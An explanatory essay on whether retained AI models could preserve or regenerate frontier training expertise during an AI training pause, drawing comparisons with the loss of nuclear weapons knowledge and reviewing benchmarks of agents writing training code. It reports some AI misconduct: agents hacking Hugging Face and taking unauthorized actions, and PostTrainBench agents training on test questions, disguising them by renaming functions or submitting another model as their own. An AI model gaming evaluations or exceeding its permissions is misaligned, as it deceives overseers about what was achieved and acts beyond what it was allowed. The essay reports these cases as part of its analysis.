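# Existing AI models as stores of training expertise during a pause

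## Training pauses, training expertise and retained models

A training pause is an agreed halt or cap on training artificial intelligence (AI) models above a set level of computation or capability. Some supporters want a pause to last for decades. In that time, the people who know how to train the largest models would find other work, retire or forget what they knew. Training expertise is the knowledge and skill needed to train a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day), from writing code to judging what to do when a training run goes wrong.

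Losing training expertise during a pause would arguably matter little. AI models already write most of the code at some of the companies that make them, and a pause would probably leave those models in service. Anyone who wanted to start training again could have these retained models write the training code, debug the machines and supply the engineering know-how that people had forgotten. A retained model is one that a developer trained before the pause and kept, whether in public use, in a laboratory or in storage.

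### What a pause stops and what it leaves running

Training produces a model's weights, the numbers (up to trillions of them) that make up the model. Using the finished model, which engineers call inference, does not change the weights, and anyone with the weights and enough chips can do it. Most pause proposals restrict training but allow inference.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to postpone AI that far exceeds human ability. The treaty would prohibit training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations (FLOP), require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose weights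 anyone can download, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is above the proposed limit. The treaty would allow ordinary use of existing models but restrict research into better training methods. It would also have governments gather AI chips into monitored sites, where inspectors could distinguish training from inference (running a trained model).

Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, wrote that this line between training and inference is suitable only if nobody has yet trained a dangerous model. Otherwise, the line has to be drawn elsewhere.

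Other proposals are looser about method but agree on this point. Guthmann (2026), in *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?*, imagines a pause in which the weights of the best models are public, teams may adjust them each year with perhaps a hundredth of the original computation, and everyone keeps improving the software around them. The plan in *we need a hardware moratorium now* would halt production of new chips for AI training but let existing data centres keep serving their current workloads. Aguirre, in *Keep the Future Human* (2023), is an exception because he would have an international agency oversee the running of models as well as their training.

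Companies have so far tried only short and partial pauses, and people don't forget how to train a model in a few weeks. OpenAI committed to two weeks without reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) after its agents hacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), and Anthropic stopped work in some of its training environments. Anthropic has since put off the first stage of training its next model until at least January 2027, according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026).

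A longer pause may never come. Researchers who signed a July 2026 letter think the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to pace the whole frontier (quoted in Fortune, 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". There is no long pause to study, so the evidence has to come from what models can do now and from older technologies, especially nuclear weapons, whose makers could also lose knowledge.

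### What it takes to make a frontier model

Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) is an unusually candid account of how the company trained SmolLM3, a small language model with 3 billion weights.

Developers begin by collecting and filtering trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) of training data. Hugging Face regards this as by far the most influential part of training. Choosing good data takes experiment more than cleverness. For instance, training on a large archive of scientific papers can make a small model worse, even though the papers look like ideal material.

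Developers next need code for pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text and other data. They also have to choose the model's internal design and the rules for adjusting its weights. Few teams start from nothing. Meta began Llama 3 from Llama 2, and Kimi K2's developers began from the design of DeepSeek-V3. A borrowed design includes the fixes from thousands of earlier experiments, even if the borrower doesn't know what went wrong in them. Much of the software is also public, including Megatron-LM, a widely used framework whose core has 93,000 lines of code.

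Pretraining at this scale requires spreading one calculation over thousands of chips that must keep exchanging results. This takes expertise in systems engineering and diagnosis, because not all faults cause a crash. Hugging Face describes how a subtle bug in splitting the work between chips silently impaired training, and how the team restarted a run after a trillion tokens. Developers guard against such losses by saving checkpoints, which are copies of the weights from which training can continue.

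Post-training then turns the pretrained model into a useful assistant or agent. An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can write code, run it, read the result and try again. Much of the skill is in setting tasks and rewards that teach the model what the developer intended. Scher and colleagues point out that current models still exploit unintended solutions despite their developers' best efforts.

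A team evaluates its models throughout development. It needs tests that distinguish good changes from bad ones early and with little compute, and it must know when to distrust those tests, because improvements in small trials sometimes disappear at full scale. The training pipeline is all the software that uses chips to train a model on data.

Scher counts only 1,000 or 2,000 technical staff at the top AI companies, and perhaps 100,000 people including hardware firms and others. A single training run needs far fewer. Hugging Face thinks two or three people with enough chips could pretrain a model like Llama 3 today. By contrast, dozens of contributors to BLOOM, an open model that followed GPT-3, spent a year building its training software and data. Knowledge published since then probably explains much of the difference. This supports the argument about retained models, at least for models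 like Llama 3.

### Explicit and tacit knowledge

Explicit knowledge, such as a training script, is written in words, symbols or code that others can copy. Tacit knowledge is unwritten, and perhaps impossible to write down; people normally get it by practice or from one another. Telling a temporary jump in a model's error rate from one that means the run is failing takes mostly tacit knowledge.

Practitioners think much of training expertise is tacit. In its playbook, Hugging Face calls training "a learning-by-doing discipline" and expects a team that trains a model every quarter to improve much faster than one that trains one every year. Tunstall, who co-wrote the playbook, says in *The Secrets to Training World-Class LLMs* that most of the decisions that matter never reach the final paper.

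But some unwritten expertise can be written down. The playbook is a long record of things that papers leave out, and now that it is published, any developer can include it in a model's training data. It is unknown how much would stay tacit if the large laboratories made the same effort, which they have had little reason to do.

A pause would erode this expertise unevenly. SmolLM3 has 3 billion weights and was trained on 11 trillion tokens, which comes to about 2 × 10^23 FLOP by the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token. That is a twentieth of DeepSeek-R1's total. Scher and colleagues would allow runs of that size with approval, provided the team used approved methods, so people could keep practising at that scale. The skills at risk are those needed for the largest runs and those the leading laboratories never published.

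### The argument in premises

Set out in steps, the case that retained models make the loss of human expertise unimportant runs as follows.

1. People can write down the expertise that a restart needs, or relearn it by trial.
2. Retained models contain that expertise or can regenerate it.
3. Somebody is able to run the models and judge their work.
4. The models stay usable for the length of the pause.
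5. The terms of the pause do not prevent this use.

If all of this holds, a restart after many years would take little longer than a restart after one.

The need for somebody to judge a model's work is easy to overlook because today that person is always there. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, but that large gaps persist in Claude's judgment about which goals to pursue. Anthropic's staff fill those gaps now, but by the end of a ten-year pause they would have left.

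The knowledge in retained models also goes out of date, because their training data contains little or nothing from after a certain date, called the knowledge cutoff, while chips and software keep changing.

Scher and colleagues' draft terms for a pause do not include controls on inference, though they concede that these would be needed if a model could automate much of AI development. Others would go further and destroy the weights of the strongest models.

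The premises may also hold only in part, in which case the work left to humans limits how fast a restart can go. Anthropic makes this point about its own offices using Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If models do a fraction *p* of the work *s* times faster, the whole job goes faster by a factor of 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*). If they do four-fifths of a restart ten times faster, for example, the whole restart goes about 3.6 times faster, and even much faster models could not raise that factor above five. The pace of the restart then depends heavily on what the last fifth involves and whether anyone is left who can do it.

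### Recall, rediscovery and substitution

People who say that models "know how to train models" may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

Recall means that a model reproduces expertise that was in its training data. If someone asks for sensible settings for a model of a given size, it gives the ones that teams have reported using. Recall is quick and needs very few chips, but it is limited to what people have written down. A model cannot recall a fault that only three laboratories encountered and none of them described.

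In rediscovery, the model works as an agent and finds the answer by experiment, whether or not anyone wrote it down. Anthropic routinely tests something close to this by giving each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025 and Claude Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026; a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic warns against reading these figures as speedups of real training. The test also has a fixed goal and returns a score quickly, which are the things rediscovery most needs. There is no quick score for a fault that appears only when thousands of chips run for weeks, and during a pause nobody could lawfully carry out the run that would reveal it.

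Substitution is a different kind of claim, because here the expertise becomes unnecessary. Nobody has to repeat the work that produced the weights. The playbook opens by saying that readers may not need to train a model at all, and that training an existing one on a trillion more tokens costs less than training a new one on ten trillion. The weights would save their owner the cost of pretraining even if the model could not answer any questions about training. Such starting points are already widely available. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, trailed the leading closed ones by less than a year in late 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). But to go beyond the retained model, someone has to continue training from its weights or begin again, and both require expertise.

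### Breakout time and the lawful restart

Breakout time is how long a party breaking a pause would need to reach a prohibited capability. The idea comes from nuclear arms control, where the 2015 agreement with Iran aimed to keep the country at least a year from a bomb. A longer breakout time gives others a better chance to notice and intervene.

The time a country would need to break out of a pause can depend more on chips than on expertise. Scher and colleagues worry that a country that already has AI chips might break out quickly, and estimate that breakout could take a decade or more if the world had dismantled its chips and the industry that makes them. A violator can assemble a team while it acquires hardware, so the slower of the two determines how long breakout takes. If acquiring chips takes ten years and rebuilding expertise takes two, the lost expertise adds almost no delay, but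 if the country already has the chips, those two years are most of the delay.

Unlike enriched uranium, which does nothing to speed up the enrichment of the next batch, existing AI models already speed up the development of their successors. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives this as the main reason progress has accelerated since the summer of 2026. A pause that begins at a higher level of capability therefore shortens breakout time, because a violator has less progress left to make and a better model to help make it.

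Lost expertise also slows an agreed restart. Scher and colleagues suggest that a halt might end with a cautious, internationally monitored project, which would need people who can tell whether a training run is going well. If those people are gone, retained models would help the project. They would help a violator in the same way, but the lawful project can hire openly, rehearse at full scale and take an extra two years if necessary. A violator has to hide its large runs or finish them before anyone can stop it.

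Retained models could also make inspection harder. Scher is reassured that there are few top researchers to interview and keep track of, "as long as it's mainly humans that you're worried about and not AIs". If an ordinary programmer with a retained model could do those researchers' work, inspectors would have tens of millions of people to watch.

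## Where nuclear weapons knowledge was kept

*Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie, 1996) sets out the standard case that people can forget how to make nuclear weapons, in a chapter that MacKenzie and another sociologist, Graham Spinardi, first published in 1995. Many people assume the opposite, including a group of American defence scholars who compared the discovery of nuclear weapons to that of fire and wrote that "it cannot be undone".

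"Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons" (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argues that making a bomb takes tacit knowledge as well as textbook physics. People pass on tacit knowledge by working together, so it is lost if one generation of designers retires without training another. After a long enough halt in design and production (the paper suggests two generations), the diagrams and perhaps some old bombs would still exist, but engineers could not simply copy them. They would have to repeat something like the original invention. In that sense, the halt would have "uninvented" the weapons.

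If this is right, the history of the bomb should show that recreating the skill was roughly as hard as creating it. It should also show that people who tried to copy a bomb built a slightly different one, because the plans did not specify everything.

### Los Alamos and its designers

The first plan for the laboratory at Los Alamos had room for 18 physicists, 20 assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later, it had a technical staff of about 3,000. In the early 1940s, leading physicists had thought the hard part of making a bomb would be producing plutonium and enriched uranium. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory because he thought designing the bomb itself would be easy. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's future director, thought its theoretical problems needed "three experienced men and perhaps an equal number of younger ones".

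Much of that growth came from practical work that the physicists had underestimated. They expected the military to supply a gun that could fire one piece of uranium into another, but no existing gun met their requirements, so they designed most of the gun themselves. In 1944 they found that plutonium from reactors gave off too many stray neutrons for a gun design. They turned to implosion, in which a shell of explosives squeezes the plutonium until it can sustain a chain reaction. The whole shell had to detonate almost simultaneously, and the explosive castings could not have cracks or bubbles. In 18 months the project supplied more than 20,000 castings for test implosions and rejected many others.

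This shows that nuclear physics was not enough, but not that the missing knowledge was tacit. The problem with plutonium was a lack of ordinary data that could be written down. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that the rest of the missing knowledge might have been explicit knowledge from other fields, such as metallurgy. The difference matters for retained models because one trained on the metallurgy literature could supply what the physicists lacked if it had been published, but perhaps not otherwise.

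The paper's interviews with nearly fifty current and retired staff of the weapons laboratories, including designers and computing specialists, bear more directly on tacit knowledge. Designers said they relied on judgment, meaning a feel for what would work and which calculations to trust. One had tried to write a classified textbook of weapons design and couldn't, because the subject was "too dynamic". A new designer took about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. In the late 1980s the United States had only about fifty good designers.

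Manufacturing relied on judgment too. When parts had small nicks or scratches, factories asked the designers to judge whether the damage mattered. In the late 1980s, designers at Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, handled about 150 to 200 of these requests a month for each weapon system. For one cruise missile warhead, engineers found no instrument as good as the human eye at telling when a metal surface was clean enough to bond.

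The designers had a motive to stress tacit knowledge, because many of them opposed a ban on nuclear tests and it helped their case if nobody could write their knowledge down. But the few laboratory staff who favoured a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge, and neither did the computing specialists, who had the most reason to defend the adequacy of their programs. A better objection is that nearly everyone interviewed had worked on advanced weapons with small margins for error. Simpler, heavier bombs have larger margins, so judgment may matter less in designing them.

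### Copying a bomb from its plans

The Soviet Union had unusually good plans from the physicist Klaus Fuchs, who gave its intelligence service a detailed diagram and description of the American plutonium bomb in 1945. The Soviet team decided that copying it would be safer than using its own design, but the work still took four years, slightly longer than the Manhattan Project. Officials questioned why the team's leader, Yuli Khariton, needed as many as 70 people to staff the design centre, but he turned out to need many times that number.

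More than twenty British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, and they later helped write a manual from memory so that Britain could duplicate the bomb. They could list its components clearly, but none of them knew how to make a crucible that could withstand molten plutonium. Britain took five years to build a bomb, and its design differed from the original. The designers changed the core because they feared that the original might go off during assembly in flight, and they filled gaps in the explosive with adhesive tape.

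Pakistan reportedly received a proven Chinese design but still needed several years to master implosion. An American official said that having a cookbook "doesn't mean that you can make a cake on the first try".

These cases fit well with the prediction about copying. They are weaker evidence about how hard it was to regain the skill, because each country also had to produce its own plutonium or enriched uranium, often with less money and industry than the United States. MacKenzie and Spinardi say that nobody can tell how long the design work alone would have taken. They also acknowledge that every other country's first test seems to have succeeded, which counts against their argument.

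The conspicuous failures were at Livermore, an American laboratory. Its staff had access to the documents at Los Alamos, yet their first two bombs fizzled in 1953, and one left its test tower standing. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* attributes the failures partly to missing skill. But Livermore was deliberately trying an unproven material, uranium hydride, so the failures are weak evidence about whether its staff could have copied a bomb that worked.

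Designing a plausible nuclear weapon seems to have been easier than building one. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* recounts the secret Nth Country Experiment, in which Livermore asked three young physicists who knew nothing about weapons to design one from unclassified information. They succeeded, but they did not have to cast the explosives or machine the plutonium.

### How far a country could forget

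MacKenzie and Spinardi's conclusion is more modest than the word "uninvention" suggests. Everyone now knows that a bomb is possible and which routes to it worked, so a later team would waste less effort. Some of the skills would survive in the nuclear power industry and among people who work with conventional explosives. A group that wanted only a crude bomb might avoid much of the work. Hydrogen bombs also seem to require less tacit knowledge once a country has an atomic bomb. Of the four countries that developed hydrogen bombs after the United States, three made the move from atomic bombs faster than it had.

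Mackenzie and Spinardi compare the need for tacit knowledge to friction, because it would slow rearmament, perhaps enough for other countries to notice in time. Disarmament would still need controls on nuclear material and governments that did not want the bomb. Their newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* gives South Africa as an example. Its small, secret programme took some short cuts, yet American intelligence could follow it in reasonable detail.

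Dennis comes to much the same view in a 2013 article for the CIA's journal, *Studies in Intelligence*. He calls a lack of tacit knowledge a "show slower", meaning that a programme without it will probably fail more often at first, cost more and take longer, but will not necessarily stop.

He adds that skills can move from people into equipment. When biologists first used the polymerase chain reaction, a way of copying DNA, each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Companies later built the technique into a machine that others could learn to use. A country that lost its skilled technicians might therefore keep some of their skill in its equipment.

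Iraq bought furnaces for casting uranium, a press for shaping explosives, high-speed cameras and useful computer programs for its nuclear weapons programme. Yet by 1991, after some fifteen years, the programme had produced at least five primitive designs and no finished one. An Israeli air raid and the difficulty of enriching uranium explain part of the delay, but MacKenzie and Spinardi also point to a shortage of skilled staff.

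The sociologist Benjamin Sims treats tacit knowledge as something that passes between people, records and objects. If he is right, counting the surviving experts is a poor way to measure what a country has forgotten. A designer may need an old test record to remember much, and may have to compare it with a warhead to understand it. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) similarly describes disarmament as "unmaking" a whole system of materials, skills and institutions, with the erosion of tacit knowledge as one part of that process.

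### Codes, test data, tooling and surviving weapons

By the end of the Cold War, the American laboratories kept much of their knowledge outside people's heads and written reports, most importantly in simulation programs. These programs, which designers called codes, calculated what happens when a weapon explodes. During the Manhattan Project, a group of women, many of them scientists' wives, had done such sums on hand-operated calculators. A modern code had between 100,000 and a million lines, and designers had many codes to choose from.

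The codes also preserved the results of old tests. Designers would not use a new code until it could reproduce those results, and where theory could not supply a number, they chose one that fit the measurements. A code therefore contained information from past explosions that nobody could have worked out from physics alone. An AI model's weights are also numbers that its developers fit to data, but there are far more of them, and few have a meaning that anyone can state.

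Tools also held some knowledge. A computer-controlled machine tool can repeat a cut that once depended on a machinist's manual skill, though MacKenzie and Spinardi found that skilled machinists were still needed.

Examining a surviving warhead can settle questions that the drawings leave open, but the warhead changes as its materials decay and corrode. Replacement parts are never quite the same as the originals, because suppliers close, materials become unavailable, and the workers who knew how to fill gaps in the specifications leave. The Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works If You Can't Test* describes a proposal to keep replacing old weapons with identical copies, which is closer to what Russia would do. The United States instead let its weapons change as it refurbished them, and relied on its scientists to judge whether the changes mattered.

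The codes were incomplete, so they still needed experienced users. Designers told MacKenzie and Spinardi that even the best codes left out major pieces of physics. One said the codes explained at best 95% of what happened, and sometimes only half. A prediction counted as "pretty good" if the explosion's energy came within 25% of it.

Even an accurate prediction did not prove that a code was sound, because a test mostly measured the combined result of everything that happened in a very short time, and several different models could fit that result. One designer warned that a model that had passed its tests might be "completely wrong for some other set of circumstances", and that nobody would know which circumstances those were. The code could not choose the approximations or recognise when a new design was too different from anything the laboratory had tested, so people had to do both.

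Simulation codes are the closest nuclear counterpart to a retained AI model. Like a model, a code can outlast the people who made it, run on any suitable computer, and be used on problems its makers never worked on. The American laboratories have had to rely on their codes while losing the people who had seen those codes succeed and fail.

### Designers who could no longer test

The first trial of this was a voluntary halt to testing that began in 1958 and lasted three years. Older staff told MacKenzie and Spinardi that people came to trust the codes more as the halt went on, especially younger people once "the old timers have left". After the halt ended, the laboratories tested how weapons aged and found that they had badly underestimated the effects of radioactive decay in tritium, a form of hydrogen that strengthens the explosion. This finding put many of the country's weapons in doubt.

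The United States again stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1992. In *Representing Time*, an anthropological study of Los Alamos, McNamara (2002) explains that the tests had also trained the staff. Newcomers worked with experienced physicists, engineers and machinists on experiments that could take years to design and prepare. Several experiments were always under way, so everyone kept practising. After testing stopped, the laboratory still had to certify every year that its weapons would work, so it turned to simulation, smaller experiments, inspection of stored weapons and data from old tests.

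Those smaller experiments partly replace nuclear tests. According to the National Academies, they show how well the codes match reality and strengthen the insight of the people who use the codes.

According to McNamara, Hugh Gusterson, an anthropologist who studied Livermore, saw the tests as proof of the designers' ability as well as the weapon's. In the Institute for Advanced Study article, Livermore designers say they have great confidence in the weapons. The article attributes this to grounds they have found since, which are the match between codes and experiments and the designers' agreement with one another. The designers' agreement is weaker evidence than an explosion, because people who learned from the same codes can share the same mistake. Some people at Los Alamos saw this danger early, and at a meeting there in 1993 one participant predicted "no shortage of people who are willing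 to certify untested weapons".

This does not mean that the weapons would fail. The codes and computers are far better than those of 1958, and designers think they now understand the effect that surprised their predecessors. But the earlier halt shows that confidence in a program can grow while nobody can check it.

### A person, a document, a code and an AI model

An AI model combines some abilities of an expert with some properties of a file.

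| | Person | Document | Simulation code | AI model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering a new question | Yes, drawing on experience | Only if the author foresaw it | Yes, if the user can set it up as a calculation | Yes, in ordinary language, but not always correctly |
| Carrying out work | Yes, including work by hand | No | Calculation only | Writes and runs software; needs people or machines for physical work |
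| Copying | Takes years of training | Immediate | Immediate, given a suitable computer | Immediate, given enough chips |
| Decay | Forgets, retires and dies | The text lasts, but its readers may lose the background to follow it | The program lasts, but its computers and experienced users may not | The weights last, but the knowledge in them goes out of date |
| Noticing its own error | Often, with help from colleagues and tests | No | Only errors that its programmers wrote checks for | Sometimes, especially if it can run a test |

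The biggest difference between the code and the AI model is how much of the user's job each can do. A weapons designer had to turn a question into a calculation, choose the approximations and interpret the answer. An AI agent can attempt all of these and then start the next experiment. In 1995, MacKenzie and Spinardi called tacit knowledge a major barrier to putting human knowledge into intelligent machines. That barrier is lower now, because a model that learns from millions of examples of engineers' code and corrections can pick up habits that no engineer stated as a rule.

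Unlike nuclear weapons, AI models can also help build their successors. The difficulty that MacKenzie and Spinardi describe comes from people having to relearn everything, and a retained model could do some of that learning for them.

Software is also quicker and easier to test. A nuclear test took months or years to prepare and destroyed any sensors close to the blast. A developer can try a change to a training script on a small model, see the result and try again the same day. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would leave the smallest training runs unrestricted, so a beginner with a retained model could legally make thousands of mistakes and learn from them. This ease of testing seems to be the best reason to expect that people would recover training expertise more easily than weapons expertise.

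An AI model can give wrong answers that sound confident. A weapons simulation code produced numbers, and experienced users knew they had to check them. An AI model also produces an explanation of why its answer is right, and someone who has never trained a large model may be unable to tell a good explanation from a bad one. Asking another copy of the same model helps only a little, because both copies have the same gaps. At the weapons laboratories, senior designers who had each seen different things go wrong reviewed every proposal.

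Large training runs are also expensive to test, and a pause would forbid them, so faults that appear only at full scale would stay hidden. A team restarting after a long pause would be much like the weapons laboratories in 1961, with tools that had worked well in every test it was allowed to run. Its errors would surface in the first big runs. Those runs would at least be legal by then, and a developer can fix a bug and start again, as Hugging Face did. The team would lose time and the use of its chips, and how much it lost would depend on how quickly somebody noticed that the run had gone wrong.

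## Writing a training pipeline

Anyone restarting training after a long pause would first have to write or repair the training pipeline. AI agents can already do much of this work for small models, and one agent has written pretraining software that runs faster than the commonly used public software. Agents do best on tasks where an automatic test can check whether each change is correct.

### A pretraining engine written by an agent

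In May 2026, researchers at Tsinghua University and OpenBMB, the open-source group behind the MiniCPM language models, released ForgeTrain. It includes language-model pretraining software that an AI agent wrote without human edits.

In *ForgeTrain* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the agent started with an empty code repository, a short description of the target model and chips, and a working training program, usually Nvidia's Megatron-LM. The agent ran this reference program once and recorded what happened inside it, including the values the model computed at each step, the corrections to its weights, and the pattern in which the chips exchanged results. It also wrote the tests that its own code would have to pass, and it could not edit them afterward.

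The agent then read part of the reference program, wrote its own version, launched a training job, read the logs, diagnosed any failure, patched the code and tried again. At first, every recorded number had to match the reference to the last bit. This test is much stricter than comparing the loss (the model's prediction error), because two bugs can cancel out and leave a loss curve that looks normal. It also makes bugs easier to find, since the first number that differs shows roughly where the mistake is. The first version to pass on eight chips ran at about 80% of Megatron-LM's speed.

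After that, the agent could change the arithmetic as long as the model still trained equally well. For example, it could merge several steps into one or have the chips exchange results while they were still calculating. The system tested each change in a real training run. If the software was faster and the model no worse, the system added the change to the baseline. Otherwise, it undid the change. A second agent looked for cheating, such as invented measurements or a workload that the first agent had made easier.

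Engineers measure the efficiency of training software by the share of the chips' peak speed that goes into arithmetic the model needs. They call this model FLOPs utilisation:

utilisation = (operations per token × tokens per second) / (number of chips × peak operations per second of one chip)

Utilisation falls when chips wait for data or for one another. The developers' code release, *ForgeTrain* (2026), reports 44.13% utilisation on 64 of Nvidia's H100 chips for a model with 0.5 billion weights, compared with about 40% for Megatron-LM. At those rates, a run that takes 30 days with Megatron-LM would take about 27 with the agent's software.

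He and colleagues later repeated the exercise for seven combinations of model and chip, using a newer agent for most of them. The agent's software beat the reference every time.

| Model size (weights) | Chip | How the chips shared the work | Reference utilisation | Agent's utilisation | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | Nvidia H100 | 2-way data | 43.9% | 46.1% | 4.9% |
| 0.6 billion | Nvidia H100 | 2-way data | 42.4% | 46.2% | 9.1% |
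| 1 billion | Nvidia H100 | 2-way data | 48.5% | 50.8% | 4.7% |
| 8 billion | Nvidia H100 | 4-way data, 2-way tensor | 48.7% | 51.2% | 5.2% |
| 16 billion | Nvidia H100 | 8-way expert | 23.5% | 27.6% | 17.7% |
| 130 million | Huawei Ascend 910 | 2-way data | 23.0% | 30.6% | 33.2% |
| 1 billion | Huawei Ascend 910 | 2-way data | 40.2% | 46.4% | 15.5% |

In data parallelism, each chip or group of chips holds a copy of the model and works on different text. Tensor parallelism splits individual layers between chips. Expert parallelism is for models that use only some of their parts for each token, with different parts placed on different chips. None of the seven combinations used pipeline parallelism, which gives different layers to different chips. Frontier runs usually combine several of these methods across thousands of chips, and their interactions cause many of the hardest bugs. He and his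 colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that their approach works for larger models, or that the agent's software is easy to maintain.

The evidence that the software trains good models is also limited to small ones. He and colleagues took two models that were already partway through pretraining and ran only the last phase, once with the agent's software and once with the reference. (The code release describes the 0.5-billion-weight model as "fully pretrained", but the paper documents only this last phase.) Only the smallest model, with 130 million weights, went through the whole process from pretraining to post-training. In all three comparisons, the average benchmark scores were within a point of each other, but individual scores varied more. With the agent's software, the 1-billion-weight model scored 4.7 points lower on a reasoning test and 3.5 points higher on a coding test.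 Each program trained the model only once, so it is hard to tell whether these differences are more than chance.

The agent also had more help than "an empty repository" suggests. Its H100 software still relies on Nvidia's libraries for some of the work. The system around the agent, called the harness, included instructions to match the reference before trying to beat it. It also included notes on which optimisations tend to help and which reduce performance before improving it. Without those notes, the agent tended to abandon any change that did not help immediately.

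Removing parts of the harness had large effects. With no harness, the agent, Claude Opus 5, sped up training of the 16-billion-weight model by storing some numbers less precisely, without establishing that the model would train as well. In another trial, He and colleagues kept the intermediate goals but removed the rule about training quality. The agent still treated an exact match as compulsory and refused to try riskier changes, so utilisation stayed near 37% instead of reaching 46.1%. Without someone to specify what training quality was acceptable, the agent was too careless in the first trial and too cautious in the second.

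The harness records some of an experienced engineer's tacit knowledge in notes and tests that any later agent can use. A laboratory expecting a pause could do the same for its own pipeline, and these notes and tests would probably be more useful to a retained model than an ordinary manual.

The time savings matter little for a restart, because Megatron-LM is public and a team could use it and accept a run that takes a tenth longer. ForgeTrain matters more as evidence that agents could replace such software if it no longer suited the available chips or the model someone wanted to train. For the 0.5-billion-weight model, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 took only about ten hours to surpass Megatron-LM's speed.

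### Post-training without starter code

Agents do less well when they have to design the training themselves. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar et al., 2026) gave each agent a pretrained model, a test to improve its score on, one H100 chip, internet access and ten hours. The agents had to hand in a finished model, but got no starter code, training data or suggested settings. The benchmark paired each of four small models with each of seven tests, making 28 combinations. The tests covered mathematics, science, coding, health advice, creative writing and the use of software tools.

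The pretrained models averaged 7.5% before any further training. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, raised this to 23.2%, while the developers' own post-trained versions averaged 51.1%. These averages weight each test in proportion to 1 / (official score − untrained score), so a test counts more if the developers' training raised its score less.

Even the rise to 23.2% partly reflects an easy fix, because pretrained models often give the right answer in the wrong format. When Rank and colleagues showed these models a few worked examples, their average score rose to 18.1% without any training. An agent can get a similar gain by training a model on a modest number of correctly formatted answers, and many online guides explain how. Going much further probably requires reinforcement learning or distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one). Every agent mainly trained its model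 to imitate example answers. Only the Claude agents tried reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, and only as an extra stage.

In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to teach a model with 4 billion weights to write short computer programs. It found a public dataset, wrote a filter to remove anything resembling the test questions, and started training on about 203,000 examples. The job timed out after nearly six hours, 38% complete. The agent cut the data to 20,000 examples, finished a run, fixed a missing file that had stopped the model from loading, and used the remaining time to train again on 30,000. The model's score rose from zero to 37.3%, and the agent's usage cost $4.62. A good engineer would have estimated how long the first run would take before starting it, but the agent recovered without help, which a beginner might not have done.

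Agents sometimes beat the developers when the goal was narrow. One agent trained SmolLM3, the model from Hugging Face's playbook, to score 91% on a test of calling software functions, compared with 84% for Hugging Face's own version. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained a Google model to score 89% on the same test, compared with 67% for Google's own version. The developers wanted a model that was good at many things, whereas the agents could sacrifice other abilities to raise one score.

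Rule-breaking is another reason for caution about those wins. The agents were not supposed to train on the test questions, but GPT-5.1 Codex Max often did so on this test, apparently because the public copy of the questions was labelled as training data. Other violations look less accidental. Claude Opus 4.6, the best agent overall, broke the rule in 12 of its 84 runs, according to an AI judge that reviewed the code. In one case it changed only the function names in the test questions. Another agent, Kimi K2.5, failed to train a usable model and submitted the developer's finished version instead. When the judge flagged a run, Rank and colleagues replaced its score with the untrained model's, but they warn that the judge can both miss violations and flag runs that followed the rules.

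In a restart, a team that judged its models only by their scores could believe that an agent had rebuilt its post-training when the agent had only trained the model on the test. Somebody would have to catch such cases, but that does not take rare expertise. A careful programmer can keep the test questions away from the agent and write new ones.

The scores date from March 2026 and probably understate what agents can do now. By then, the best score on PostTrainBench had more than doubled in about six months, from Claude Sonnet 4.5's 9.9%. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities of this kind are rising fast and becoming harder to measure. Better agents might close much of the gap on these 28 tasks, but training a small model for one test in ten hours would still be much easier than turning a frontier model into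 a reliable general assistant.

### Speeding up a small training run

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model, with 124 million weights, to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. Between May 2024 and March 2026, contestants cut the time from 45 minutes to under 90 seconds, a 31-fold speedup. The contest is a useful test because it has a long record of what people achieved and some of its ideas work at much larger scale. Muon, a rule for updating weights that came out of the contest, was later used to train Kimi K2.

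Most of the speedup came from ideas that already existed. Techniques taken straight from papers or software libraries gave roughly a 6.7-fold gain, adaptations of earlier work another threefold, and inventions made during the contest about 1.6-fold. The total speedup is the product of these three gains. A restart would mostly need the first two kinds of idea, because it would aim to recover an old level of skill. The record makes this kind of work look a little more successful than it is, because it omits failed attempts.

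In 2025, agents were poor even at repeating what contestants had done. Rank and colleagues cite a benchmark in which the best agents, given hints, recovered only 46% of the speedup people had achieved. By early 2026, four of the contest's official records credited an AI agent alongside a human partner. One of those agents, Station, discovered that the software had been silently ignoring one of its settings, a problem people had missed for months.

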